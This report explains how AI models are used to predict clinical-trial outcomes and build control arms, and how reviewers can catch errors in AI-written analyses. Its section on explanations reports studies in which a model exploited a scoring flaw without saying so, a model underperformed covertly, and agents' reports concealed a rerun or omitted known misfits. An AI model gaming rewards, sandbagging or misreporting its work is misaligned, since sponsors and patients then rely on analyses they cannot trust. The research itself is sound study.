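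Each model made predictions in two versions. One had the full description of the trial, and the other had the same description without the drug's name and details. The score is:

interventional skill = 1 − (mean squared error with the drug shown / mean squared error with the drug hidden)

A score of 0.20 means that knowing the drug removes a fifth of the remaining error. Zero means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it makes the predictions worse. One simulator learned only from earlier results in the registry, using an ensemble of decision trees. The other three models were general language models that read the trial's protocol. The middle columns compare each model with a constant guess, the average effect in the older trials:

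| Model | Error removed, drug hidden | Error removed, drug shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry-trained simulator | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

None of the registry-trained simulator's accuracy came from knowing the drug, although all four models look useful in the column with the drug shown. The simulator could predict roughly how large a difference trials of that kind report from the type of patient, the outcome and the comparator alone. Its negative score mostly reflects how it encoded the text. Other encodings gave scores just below zero, so the result is best read as no detectable skill rather than harm. Chance variation in the trials' own results does not explain the low score,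 since it would still have allowed a score of about 0.87.

Even when the drug's name is hidden, the entry criteria and the outcome often imply what kind of drug a trial tests. Given only the censored description, Claude Haiku 4.5 named the right drug class 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The scores therefore measure only what the drug's identity adds, and understate how much the models use knowledge of the drug overall.

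Koyun also tested how Claude Sonnet 5 responded to altered descriptions. Swapping the two arms should reverse the sign of the prediction, and it did in 86% of 742 contrasts. The registry-trained simulator reversed its sign in only 7%. In a second test, Koyun replaced the real drug with an unrelated one. This was usually the cholesterol drug ezetimibe, but in trials of heart and metabolic disease it was the allergy drug loratadine. The squared error was 1.87 times as high as when the drug was hidden, so the model was clearly using the drug's identity. Both tests used a longer description that included text written when the results were posted, which can hint at the outcome.

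### From predicted effects to control arms

Treatment effects are harder to predict than control-arm outcomes in one important respect, because a new drug has few or no past patients to learn from. A model with low interventional skill may therefore still produce a good control arm. High interventional skill doesn't guarantee a good control arm, because a model can be wrong about the overall level of outcomes by a similar amount in both arms and still predict the difference between them accurately.

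Koyun argues that the registry-trained simulator's failure counts against using such simulators to replace or shrink control arms. Another of Koyun's experiments supports this more directly, because when the simulator predicted each arm's result separately, even its better version had an error only about a quarter lower than that of a constant guess. However, models trained on patient records have much more information than a registry entry provides. The 0.20 result is also not a limit, since it comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and stronger language models have appeared since.

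*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 published trial results with predictions from HealthFormer, a model trained on detailed health measurements from over 15,000 people. The model predicted the direction of change correctly every time, and 30 of its predictions fell within the trial's 95% interval. But most of the comparisons involved treatments already known to work, so assuming that every treatment improves its target would also get the direction right. A comparison with the drug hidden would help in judging the model.

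The sizes of the effects are more informative. HealthFormer predicted almost the same fall in LDL cholesterol for two statins, 24.7% for rosuvastatin and 25.1% for atorvastatin, but the trial found falls of 46% and 37%. It predicted a 10.1% fall in blood pressure with ramipril, compared with 2.4% in the trial. Lutsker and colleagues say that the model learns associations, and they do not present its predictions as causal estimates.

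They also tested it on 200 people in a nutrition trial that they had kept out of training. The average correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.64 when the model received measurements taken during the six months of the trial, and 0.39 when it received only baseline data, which is all a prognostic digital twin may use.

### Uncertainty on later trials

A model that is often wrong can still be useful if its error estimates are reliable. Koyun's registry-trained simulator set its 90% intervals from its past errors. They contained 91% of the results in held-out trials from the training period and only slightly fewer, 87%, in later trials. But the intervals were very wide, averaging about 60 percentage points in the trials from the training period. Claude Sonnet 5 gave intervals of about 23 points, which contained the true result only 70% of the time. The smaller language models'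 intervals contained it 58% to 63% of the time.

Another approach is to use only the predictions that seem most reliable. Interval width helped identify these. Claude Sonnet 5's average error was 3.9 points on the quarter of contrasts for which it gave the narrowest intervals, compared with 9.8 points overall. Guaranteeing a particular average error was harder. Koyun used older trials to choose a cut-off that should have kept the registry-trained simulator's average error at 8 points, but the error on later trials was 10.0. Change over time explains only part of this, because the error was 9.5 on other trials from the same period as those used to choose the cut-off.

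### Simulated trials with a known answer

In a real trial, nobody knows the true treatment effect exactly. *Psych-ECA* (Bhagat and Choudhary, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating psychiatric patients for whom the true effect is known. Each treated patient has an untreated copy with the same random ups and downs. The program then degrades the data in realistic ways by adding measurement error and making the outside patients differ from the trial patients. It can also make sicker patients visit the clinic more often, which makes the average record look worse than the average patient.

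The benchmark compares eight ways of building a control arm from outside patients' records, including the developers' own method, SCRIBE. The table shows results for four. Errors and coverage are for depression, which is scored on a 27-point scale, while false-positive rates combine depression, anxiety and psychosis. A sound test would have a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Method | Typical error per patient | Coverage of 90% intervals | False positives, visits unrelated to severity | Moderately related | Strongly related |
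|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching to similar patients | 2.34 | 86% | 54% | 4% | 0% |
| Linear mixed model | 2.82 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 54% |
| SCRIBE without its corrections | 2.47 | 62% | 46% | 46% | 58% |
| SCRIBE | 2.31 | 96% | 50% | 17% | 0% |

Bhagat and Choudhary emphasise that SCRIBE is accurate and well calibrated. Its intervals for individual patients do contain the true value about as often as they should, but it still produced false positives in half of the trials with unrelated visits. A control arm needs a calibrated mean, which good coverage for individuals does not provide, because an interval for one patient is too wide to reveal a small error that affects everyone. Suppose that predictions typically miss by 2.3 points, so a 90% interval extends 3.8 points either way. If every prediction is also 0.6 points too high, coverage falls only from 90% to 89%. In the average of 300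 patients, random error shrinks to 2.3/√300 ≈ 0.13 points, but the shared error is still 0.6 points, more than four times as large.

The evidence for SCRIBE's advantage is weak. Each false-positive rate comes from only 24 simulated trials. SCRIBE's rate of 17% represents four false positives, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 36%. Simple matching was nearly as accurate as SCRIBE, had less bias in all three conditions, and produced no more false positives when visits depended on severity.

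The benchmark also favours SCRIBE, as its developers acknowledge, because the program that creates the patients uses the same kind of equation as the method. Real patients are less simple than the simulated ones: they may relapse suddenly, change treatment or have several illnesses at once. Simulated benchmarks like this one are therefore most useful for rejecting methods, since success on simplified patients is much weaker evidence than failure. For example, carrying each patient's first score forward gave false positives in 96% of trials, and a method that fails so badly on simplified patients is unlikely to be safe on real ones.

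### When the model may have read the results

Language models learn from text that can include journals, press releases and trial registries. If that text includes a trial's results, the model's "prediction" may be partly recall, a problem called contamination. *DeepImagine* (2026), which describes a method for predicting trial outcomes, warns that older benchmarks include trials whose outcomes probably appear in language models' training data.

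Contamination could inflate interventional skill in particular, because a drug's name helps a model recognise a trial as well as predict its result. Hiding the name may therefore also stop the model from recalling the result. Koyun checked for contamination with Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data ended in December 2023. The model's skill was 0.01 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.12) on 217 contrasts from trials that finished and were published after that date, and 0.10 on the rest.

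There are too few trials to tell whether this is a sign of memory, though it looks like one. The interval for 0.01 includes both zero skill and the full 0.10. The interval for the difference between the two groups is −0.24 to 0.06, and both groups would need to be four or five times larger to give an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 0.10. With the longer descriptions, the model's skill was 0.09 on the later trials and did not drop. Claude Sonnet 5 is the model with clear skill, but its training data run to January 2026, so there were no later trials to show how much of its 0.20 is memory.

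Other studies have not settled the question. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested whether language models could predict which drug targets would enter trials for a disease. A standard measure of ranking accuracy, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, changed by only −0.007 after the models' training cutoffs (95% interval −0.035 to 0.021). Memory of particular trials therefore seems to have contributed little. But companies announce some trials before they start, so a model's training data might mention a trial that began after its cutoff.

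Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, suspect contamination in Claude Opus 4.5. The model scored 80% on questions about whether a trial would meet its endpoint when the trials had reported before its cutoff, and 58% on a later set, where guessing would score 50%. But GPT-5's score also fell, from 78% to 58%, and they do not list that model as contaminated. The later questions were probably just harder. Two simpler models trained on past trials, a random forest and a small neural network, scored 66% and 68% on the later set.

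Contamination can also undermine covariate adjustment. Adjusting for a bad model's predictions is safe only if they use nothing from after randomisation. If a language model has seen patients' outcomes, its predictions may contain part of the drug's effect, and adjusting for them would remove that part from the estimate. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) could not rule this out in one of its three case studies, because OpenAI does not disclose what its models were trained on. Another case study used private data, which is a much better safeguard.

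### Predictions made before the results

Recording a prediction before a trial's results are released rules out both contamination and tuning to the known result. On 8 September 2023, three days before the detailed results of FLAURA2 came out, the French lung cancer specialist Michaël Duruisseaux posted a prediction for the trial, which tested the drug osimertinib with or without chemotherapy. *Prospective validation of an EGFR-Mutated NSCLC mechanistic computational disease model*, by Duruisseaux, Masson and colleagues, reports a predicted hazard ratio of 0.602 for cancer progression or death, compared with 0.62 in the trial (95% interval 0.49 to 0.79). For patients on the combination, the predicted median time to progression or death was 25.9 months, and the actual median was 25.5.

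This is an impressive match, but some information about the trial was available beforehand. AstraZeneca had announced months earlier that the combination delayed progression, so the direction of the result was public. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Novadiscovery trial simulation predicts close phase 3 results for AstraZeneca* (2023), the team based its 5,000 virtual patients on 30 real ones from the trial's own safety phase. Any prediction between 0.49 and 0.79 would have fallen inside the trial's interval, and the team does not compare its model with a simple guess based on earlier trials of similar combinations. Its summary also gives no median for the control arm, which received osimertinib alone.

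The company behind the software did predict a control arm the following month. For MARIPOSA, which compared osimertinib with a combination of two other drugs, Novadiscovery (2023) predicted a median of 18.1 months to progression on osimertinib and a hazard ratio of 0.60. The trial found 16.6 months and 0.70. The medians may differ partly because the trial counted deaths as well as progression. If the simulated patients had replaced the real controls, the combination's advantage would have shrunk from 7.1 months to 5.6. That would not have changed the trial's conclusion, but an error of the same size could hide a smaller benefit.

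Two good predictions are limited evidence. A simulator that is close 70% of the time would be close on both about half the time. Developers are also more likely to publicise successes than failures, so outsiders need to know how many predictions a company sealed as well as how many came true.

Keeping modellers blind to existing results is a partial substitute. *Advances and critical aspects in cancer treatment development using digital twins* describes a test on eight chemotherapy trials, with the modellers blind to the results of the last four. Blinding works for people building equations, but it is much less reliable with a language model that may have been trained on the papers.

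CT Open is an attempt to run sealed tests on a large scale. Four times a year, anyone can submit predictions for trials that are about to report, and an automated search then removes any trial whose results had already appeared. Researchers checked 50 trials that had passed the search and found one doubtful case, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. The first live round closed on 31 May 2026. Participants predict which arm will do better or whether a trial will succeed, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could predict the level of outcomes in a control arm.

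A randomised trial could provide that test at little extra cost. Before anyone sees the outcomes, the sponsor would give an independent party the frozen model and its prediction for the control arm. The prediction would later be compared with the outcomes of the trial's real controls. Such tests are still scarce. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of models that simulate how patients change over time and under treatment, found only 14 studies that met its strict definition, and it lists prospective evaluation at several centres among the field's unmet requirements.

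## How do AI modellers make errors that nobody notices?

A simulator can fail a test against real trials because its method is weak or because its programmer set it up wrongly. When the programmer is an AI modeller, setup errors can be hard to see.

In the earlier example, a sponsor tests a cancer drug on 150 patients and compares them with past patients on chemotherapy. Suppose an AI modeller writes the program that selects the past patients and calculates their one-year survival. If the program looks for a column that the registry does not have, it crashes and the error is obvious. If the plan includes patients aged 18 and over but the code includes only those over 18, the modeller has made a coding slip. The program may still run and give a reasonable figure, but anyone who compares the code with the plan can find the mistake.

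A specification error is in the plan, so a second programmer who follows the plan gets the same number. The number looks plausible because it is the correct answer to a slightly different question. Specification errors and coding errors are harder to tell apart when one AI system writes both the plan and the code. If it wrongly puts "over 18" in both, a reader who compares them will find no contradiction.

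### Seven common faults

| Fault | Example | Why it looks fine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time zero | The program counts patients as treated if they ever started the drug, so those who died while waiting for it become controls. | Both survival curves have ordinary shapes. |
| Wrong estimand | The sponsor wants the effect of prescribing the drug, but the program drops everyone who stopped taking it. | The result describes real patients, though only those who tolerated the drug. |
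| Leaked outcome | A model that should use only baseline data also uses the year's total of clinic visits, which is low for patients who died early. | The model predicts survival unusually well. |
| Mishandled dropout | In a disease that steadily worsens, the program gives patients who left early their last recorded score. | The final table has no gaps. |
| Wrong unit or default | Nobody sets the simulator's dropout rate, so it keeps its default of zero. | The simulated trial runs normally. |
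| Mismatched groups | The program subtracts a low-dose arm's result from a high-dose arm's and labels the difference "drug versus placebo". | Both numbers match the trial's records. |
| Best of many runs | The modeller trains a generator 20 times and reports the run that most favours the drug. | That run, taken alone, follows the plan. |

*BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in computational biology, sorts failed runs into categories such as misread inputs, wrong contrasts and omitted samples.

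The errors can be as large as the effects that trials look for. In the time-zero example, suppose that a cancer kills 5% of the surviving patients each month and that 500 of 1,000 patients intend to take a useless drug, which they can start only after three months. By then 71 of the 500 have died, and the program counts them as untreated. After a year, 270 patients are alive in each half of the original 1,000, but the program calculates:

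treated: 270 / 429 = 63%

untreated: 270 / 571 = 47%

The immortal time described earlier makes the useless drug appear to add 16 percentage points to one-year survival, about as much as the sponsor in the earlier example hoped to gain from a real one.

### Right numbers, wrong groups

An early version of Koyun's benchmark of registered trials, since repaired, had a serious problem with mismatched groups. A program had paired the arms in its 11,274 contrasts using their text descriptions. Koyun drew 100 contrasts at random and used Claude Sonnet 5 to check them against the registry. Every number was right, but the model accepted only 76 of the pairings. Koyun reviewed the other 24 by hand and found that five were valid and 19 were not.

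The review found three faults. Some contrasts compared a drug with the same drug at another dose. Some compared arms from different stages of a trial, for example in a crossover study, where patients switch treatments partway through. Others came from double-dummy trials, in which each patient takes one real treatment and a placebo that looks like the other. The description of the experimental arm therefore includes the word "placebo", and the program had misclassified that arm as the control. Checking the arithmetic could not have exposed these faults, because each number was the true result of some arm.

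Koyun added a rule against each fault, using the registry's own labels for the arms. The rules removed 1,510 contrasts, changed the pairing of 375 and added 240. In a new sample of 100 pairings, 96 were valid.

The repair also lowered a headline result. With the longer trial descriptions, Claude Sonnet 5's interventional skill (the share of error that knowing the drug removes) fell from 0.39 to 0.27. The repair had removed the contrasts on which the drug's details helped the model most. In a comparison of two doses, those details give the dose, and the longer descriptions often hint at the outcome.

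An earlier fault had pushed the score the other way. In a preliminary build, a faulty join between tables dropped all the drug descriptions and many of the names, so the language model's measured skill was about zero. If Koyun had stopped there, the benchmark would have seemed to show that the model made no use of the drug. Koyun directed the work and used language models as coding assistants, so it is unclear whether a person or a model introduced the faults.

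### Programs that run and are wrong

Building an external control arm requires finding the right patients in a hospital's records, where one table may list the drugs doctors ordered and another the drugs patients received. In *VirtualTrialHarness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three AI systems on this task with an artificial database of 1,024 tables. They compared their own system with adapted versions of HealthFlow and EmulatRx, which Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* likens to a team of medical experts. Each system worked through 24 trial protocols twice, and a run was correct only if all five outputs, from the patient list to the final counts, matched a reference.

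| System (48 runs each) | Program ran | All five outputs usable | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' own | 46 | 46 | 44 |
| HealthFlow, adapted | 41 | 18 | 1 |
| EmulatRx, adapted | 23 | 3 | 0 |

Many of these failures would have been obvious, because the program returned an empty list of patients. But 18 HealthFlow runs returned usable outputs, and 17 of those contained at least one error. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined, the causes included faulty links between patient identities and a corrected instruction that the system had not applied. Li and colleagues designed the task and adapted the rival systems themselves, so their ranking of the systems is weaker evidence than their finding that most of the usable outputs were wrong.

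Correcting an AI modeller can also introduce errors. In 192 runs of a system tested by its developers, clarifying one requirement fixed 19 wrong results but made 11 right ones wrong.

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo a published survival analysis using real clinical data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. The model wrote its own plan in nine runs and received one in the other nine. Seventeen of the 18 runs finished, and their simple survival estimates were nearly identical.

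In two of the three modes of use, all six runs in which the model wrote its own plan lost the same 184 eyes out of 5,978, because the code excluded eyes that fell exactly on a boundary. The supplied plan included an instruction, with an explanation, to leave the number of injections out of a regression. Every run that split patients' follow-up into intervals included it anyway, and in four of the eight completed runs the hazard ratio came out between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.43. One of those runs also created 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949, which raised a measure of predictive accuracy from 0.75 to 0.87, with nothing in the output to show that the improvement was false.

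Most of these were coding slips, and Wu and colleagues found them because they had the original study's code and results. A sponsor with a new trial has no such reference. The human analysis was also flawed, because its main regression did not correct for two eyes belonging to the same patient, and the model's runs left out the same correction.

*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger sample, drawn from causal analyses in economics. Zhang and colleagues created 100 artificial datasets, each with a reference estimate, and asked seven language models to write the analysis. Of the 426 programs that ran, 40 (9.4%) gave an estimate more than 50% away from the reference. Another 26 (6.1%) gave no usable estimate, which a user would probably notice. Tightening the tolerance from 50% to 10% raises the total failure rate from 15.5% to 27.2%. Among programs that ran, 98%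 of one Claude model's passed, compared with 22% of Kimi's. The failure rate fell from 56% to 15.5% as Zhang and colleagues revised the scoring, so much of the apparent error had come from the benchmark.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated the design from the code by having each model commit to a design before writing a program for it. The programs recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases, which rose to 51.5% when the models received the reference design and its conventions. Among cases where the program ran under both designs, the rate rose from 36% to 98.5%, so a program that ran was almost always right once the specification was right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the reference included conventions they had not been given, and some of their own choices may have been defensible.

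*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) used a problem much like building an external control arm. The data come from a job-training experiment with a known result, but survey respondents replace the randomised controls. When a language model wrote and ran its own analysis, the error in its estimate was not reliably smaller than the true effect.

### A better fit from a worse model

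Pharmacometric models describe how a drug moves through the body and what it does there. *Pharmacometrics in the Age of Large Language Models* found only a handful of studies of language models in this field, most of which tested whether the code was valid and the task was completed. *PKGPT* (Kwack, Kong and colleagues, 2026) went further by comparing an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with a human expert on three public datasets.

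For the antibiotic tobramycin, the agent's model fitted the data slightly better than the expert's, but it estimated a peripheral volume of 149 litres, compared with the expert's 13. Peripheral volume is the amount of fluid the drug appears to spread into beyond the blood and the organs it reaches first. Tobramycin stays mostly in the fluid outside cells, so 10 to 15 litres would be normal, and 149 litres is more than twice the volume of a typical patient's whole body. The agent also missed the influence of kidney function and body weight. For each dataset, Kwack and colleagues compared the expert's model with the best of three agent runs and reported the other runs in a supplement. The other two tobramycin runs used a different structure for the body.

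AI-written simulation code can match all the available data and still describe something physically impossible. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, gave 16 language models measurements of simulated and real devices and asked for working simulations. One simulation of a battery-driven motor matched all the data, including five experiments withheld from the language models. Yet it took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The language model had fitted a single physical constant as two separate numbers, and other wrong values compensated for the difference. A trial simulator could similarly match overall survival with a relapse rate that is too high and a death rate after relapse that is too low. It would then overstate the benefit of a drug that prevents relapse.

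Default values are another risk. If an agent forgets to set a parameter, the simulation software uses the default, gives at most a warning and still produces a plausible curve, according to Frochte and Schmidt.

Better models and tools reduce these errors. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested how well models prepare data from a long-running survey. The best model's datasets gave exactly the right regression coefficients. The worst model's scripts ran without warnings, and only a cell-by-cell comparison exposed its mistakes. *DARE* (2026) reports that a tool for finding suitable functions in the statistical language R raised accuracy on biostatistics and epidemiology tasks from 31% to 75%. Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests, so current error rates are probably lower. But rarer errors are also harder to find, because a reviewer who has seen many correct analyses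 has less reason to suspect the next one.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Analysts can also disagree without anyone making a clear mistake. In one experiment, 29 human teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents in 4,946 runs across that dataset and two others, and told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid. The rest still reached conflicting conclusions, and on one dataset they disagreed about the direction of the effect.

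Describing the hypothesis to the agent as plausible or implausible changed its conclusions only modestly, but asking it to search for supporting results changed them a lot. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most eager instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The auditor reduced this gap but did not close it. A sponsor could therefore obtain a favourable analysis that looks sound by itself, and nobody else would see the unfavourable ones unless the sponsor disclosed every run.

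*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared people and agents on the referee data. It classed 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the ag
analyses as concluding there was bias. The agents' conclusions fell into two tight clusters, while the human conclusions were more evenly spread. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a language model can give different results even when the prompt and settings are identical.

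In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same financial data and six hypotheses, and traced their disagreements to particular choices. The agents disagreed much as human teams had, though they tried a narrower range of methods. On the yearly trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. Nearly all of that spread came from some agents measuring volume in dollars and others in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points. The request had not specified the estimand, so each agent chose one, perhaps with no indication that others would choose differently.

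Agreement between agents is not strong evidence that their estimate is right either. When Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five top-rated reports, the estimates moved much closer together, largely because the agents imitated them. Agents can also make the same error from the start, as in the six runs that lost the same 184 eyes. In an early test by Zhang and colleagues, models from two different companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428.

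### What an explanation is worth

An AI modeller can explain its choices in the reasoning it writes while working and in its final report. These explanations may omit what actually determined the result, or they may accurately describe a bad choice. The second problem is more likely with a specification error, because a modeller that does not recognise that its time zero is wrong cannot report the mistake.

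In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of six settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. An AI modeller could likewise use a column that leaks the outcome and not mention it.

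Those models are now old, and they could easily use the hints without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint in writing to benefit from it, the written reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint. A long calculation is therefore hard to leave out of an explanation, but many specification errors are single choices, such as which date column starts the clock. OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that a model did worse work on some tasks without saying so.

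Studies of data analysis support the same conclusion. In Wu and colleagues' study, the written results matched the program's output in nearly every run, so the reports usually repeated any errors the program had made. One run crashed, and its summary gave figures from a corrected rerun without disclosing this. Good plans did not reliably produce good code, and the two best plans led to the worst outputs.

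Zhang and colleagues checked whether a model's text stated the true direction of effect. It did in 68% of the correct analyses and 60% of the incorrect ones. If 84.5% of programs that run are correct, a correctly stated direction raises the probability that a program is correct to only about 86%. Their scorer only searched for keywords, so a careful reader might learn more from the text.

Human researchers' assurances can also be wrong. Gao and Xiao used AI agents to recheck ten published studies, and in five of them the study's own data did not support an explicit claim that the result was robust.

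Explanations are still worth asking for, mainly because they show reviewers where to look. A statistician may need hours to find the time zero in a thousand lines of code, but can spot the problem in seconds if the plan includes the sentence "follow-up starts at diagnosis". This works even if the modeller sees nothing wrong with the choice, because the reviewer only needs to know what the choice was. An admission of a fault is also more informative than an assurance that there is none, since a modeller has little reason to invent a fault.

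In 40 of Frochte and Schmidt's runs, the agent delivered a simulation that did not fit even the data used to build it. The agent mentioned the misfit in its report in only about half of those runs, so a client who relied on the reports alone could have rejected about 20 of the faulty simulations but would have accepted the rest.

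## Which checks catch errors without relying on the modeller's explanation?

An AI modeller's report can omit the fault that determined the result, so a sponsor needs checks that don't depend on the modeller's explanation. These checks compare the analysis with a design written by someone else, a second program, data with a known answer, or the outcomes of real patients. Each check misses some errors, as following one error through all four shows.

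### A false gain of 19 points

Suppose a cancer kills patients at a constant rate of 0.05 a month, or about 5% of survivors each month, and a new treatment has no effect. The treated patients join a single-arm trial six months after diagnosis, while the controls come from a registry that follows people from diagnosis. An AI modeller writes a program that measures everyone's survival from diagnosis and reports the share alive at 12 months.

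At a constant death rate, the share of patients alive after t months is e^(−0.05t). The registry patients are at risk for all 12 months. The treated patients are at risk for only six, because anyone who died in the first six months could not have joined the trial:

controls: e^(−0.05 × 12) = 0.549, or 55%

treated: 1 × e^(−0.05 × 6) = 0.741, or 74%

The useless treatment appears to save 19 patients in every 100. With 150 treated patients and 2,000 controls, the standard error is 3.7 points, so the false gain is five standard errors from zero. Both percentages are ordinary for a serious cancer, and nothing in the output looks wrong.

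A correct program would measure survival from six months after diagnosis in both groups and leave out registry patients who had died by then. Twelve months later, 55% of each group would be alive.

### A written specification of the trial

A comparison with outside patients imitates a hypothetical randomised trial. Epidemiologists therefore use target trial emulation, in which they specify that trial before they use the data: who could join, which treatments they would get, how and when treatments would be assigned, when follow-up would start, which outcome would be measured and how the data would be analysed.

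In a randomised trial, a patient meets the entry criteria, joins a group and starts follow-up at about the same time. A good specification gives all three dates for each group separately. For the program above, in months after diagnosis, they are:

| Event | Treated | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the entry criteria | 6 | 0 |
| Joins a group | 6 | 0 |
| Follow-up starts | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer can catch the error from this specification without reading any code, because it shows that the treated patients' follow-up starts six months before they could have joined. A vaguer specification, such as "The outcome is overall survival, measured from diagnosis", would not have helped, because that is a normal sentence in a cancer protocol and most readers would pass over it.

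The specification works best if its writer has not seen the modeller's plan, because someone who has seen it can easily copy choices that already look settled. The specification can't show that the program follows it.

### Independent reprogramming

Trial statisticians often have a second programmer recreate the main results from the specification and raw data, without seeing the first program. The team then compares the two sets of output and must explain any difference beyond rounding.

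If the specification starts follow-up at month six but the modeller's code starts it at diagnosis, the modeller's code will show a 19-point benefit and the second program will show none, so the team will look for the cause. But if the specification also starts follow-up at diagnosis, both programs will return 74% and 55%. The check will then miss the error, and the agreement will make the result look more reliable.

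A variation is to give the second analyst only the clinical question and the data. That person has to choose a time zero, and may choose a better one. The drawback is that two competent analysts will also differ on defensible choices, as Gao and Xiao's 150 agents did, so someone has to check every difference to find the mistakes.

### Data with a known answer

A tester can also simulate patients for whom the true effect is zero and run the unchanged program on them. Any estimated effect larger than chance would explain is an error. With this time-zero fault, a single simulated trial of 150 treated patients would nearly always show a statistically significant benefit.

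The result depends on whether the tester simulates the delay before entry. Using the same death rate for everyone, the program would report:

| Delay before treated patients join | Treated alive at 12 months | Controls alive | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| 3 months | 64% | 55% | 9 points |
| 6 months | 74% | 55% | 19 points |
| 9 months | 86% | 55% | 31 points |

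A test in which every simulated patient joins the trial on the day of diagnosis corresponds to the top row, where the faulty program passes. If an AI modeller's analysis does not account for the delay between diagnosis and entry, its test data probably won't either. Keeping the real patients' diagnosis and entry dates and simulating only their deaths partly solves this, because the real dates already contain the delay. However, each treated patient's simulated risk of death has to begin at entry, or some will die before joining the trial.

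Smaller faults take more simulated trials to find. If a sound test has a 5% false positive rate, 1,000 trials estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests whether a Bayesian model's uncertainty is right on the model's own terms. The tester:

1. draws a "true" treatment effect from the model's prior;
2. uses the model to simulate a dataset with that effect;
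3. fits the model to the dataset and takes, say, 99 draws from the posterior;
4. counts how many of the 99 draws are smaller than the true effect.

If the draws are independent and the fitting code is correct, the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, because the true effect and the posterior draws come from the same distribution given the data. Over 1,000 repetitions, about 100 counts should fall in each tenth of the range. If too many fall near both ends, the model's uncertainty ranges are too narrow.

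The procedure is good at exposing errors in fitting code. It could also expose the counting of generated patients as real ones, provided each repetition draws a new sample of real controls and retrains the generator. In the earlier example of 50 real and 450 generated controls, about 23% of true effects would fall outside the 95% intervals instead of the expected 5%.

But the test misses the time-zero error completely. The model assumes that everyone is at risk from diagnosis, so some of its simulated treated patients die in the first six months, just as untreated patients do. When the model is fitted to those simulated data, it recovers the true effect and its intervals are sound. The error is that the simulated patients differ from the real ones, and the test can't detect this because it uses no real patient data.

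### Tests of expected behaviour

Even when the correct result is unknown, a tester can sometimes predict how a change to the input should affect it. Swapping the labels of the two arms should reverse the sign of the effect. Converting every date from months to days should leave the survival percentages unchanged. Entering every patient twice should leave the estimate unchanged but shrink its standard error.

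The faulty program passes all three. With the labels swapped, it outputs −19 points, the exact reverse of its original incorrect result. These tests are still worth running because they catch mixed-up arms and unit errors and take almost no effort.

The most useful test here is a table of deaths by month. If the treated patients had been at risk from diagnosis, about 39 of the 150 (26%) would have died in the first six months, but the table has no deaths in that period. A treatment that nobody has yet received can't prevent deaths, so a reviewer who sees six months of zeros knows that survival time was counted from too early a date. A smooth survival curve with a flat beginning contains the same information, but readers may mistake it for a strong early effect.

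For models that are supposed to capture drug effects, Koyun set two criteria before running the unrelated-drug test described earlier: the predicted effect should shrink, and the slope should be below 0.5. The effect shrank by an average of 7.3 percentage points in placebo-controlled trials, but the slope was 0.59, so the model passed the first criterion and failed the second. If the criteria hadn't been set in advance, it would have been easy to report only the shrinkage.

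### Outcomes the drug cannot affect

A negative-control outcome is one that the treatment cannot influence but the suspected bias can. The analyst runs the same program on that outcome, and any apparent effect must come from bias, a coding error or chance.

Suppose a tenth of the deaths in the example are from accidents and other causes the drug can't affect. The program would report that 2.6% of treated patients died of these causes within a year, against 4.5% of controls. A cancer drug shouldn't appear to prevent accidents, so this difference is a clear warning of an error. But in a trial of 150 patients, it means about four deaths where seven were expected, and the chance of a statistically significant difference is less than 30%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,000 treated patients.

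The outcome also has to be subject to the same bias. A broken wrist in the months after diagnosis does not stop anyone from joining a trial, so if the analyst has complete medical records for both groups, wrist fracture rates will not differ and the check will not detect the immortal time bias.

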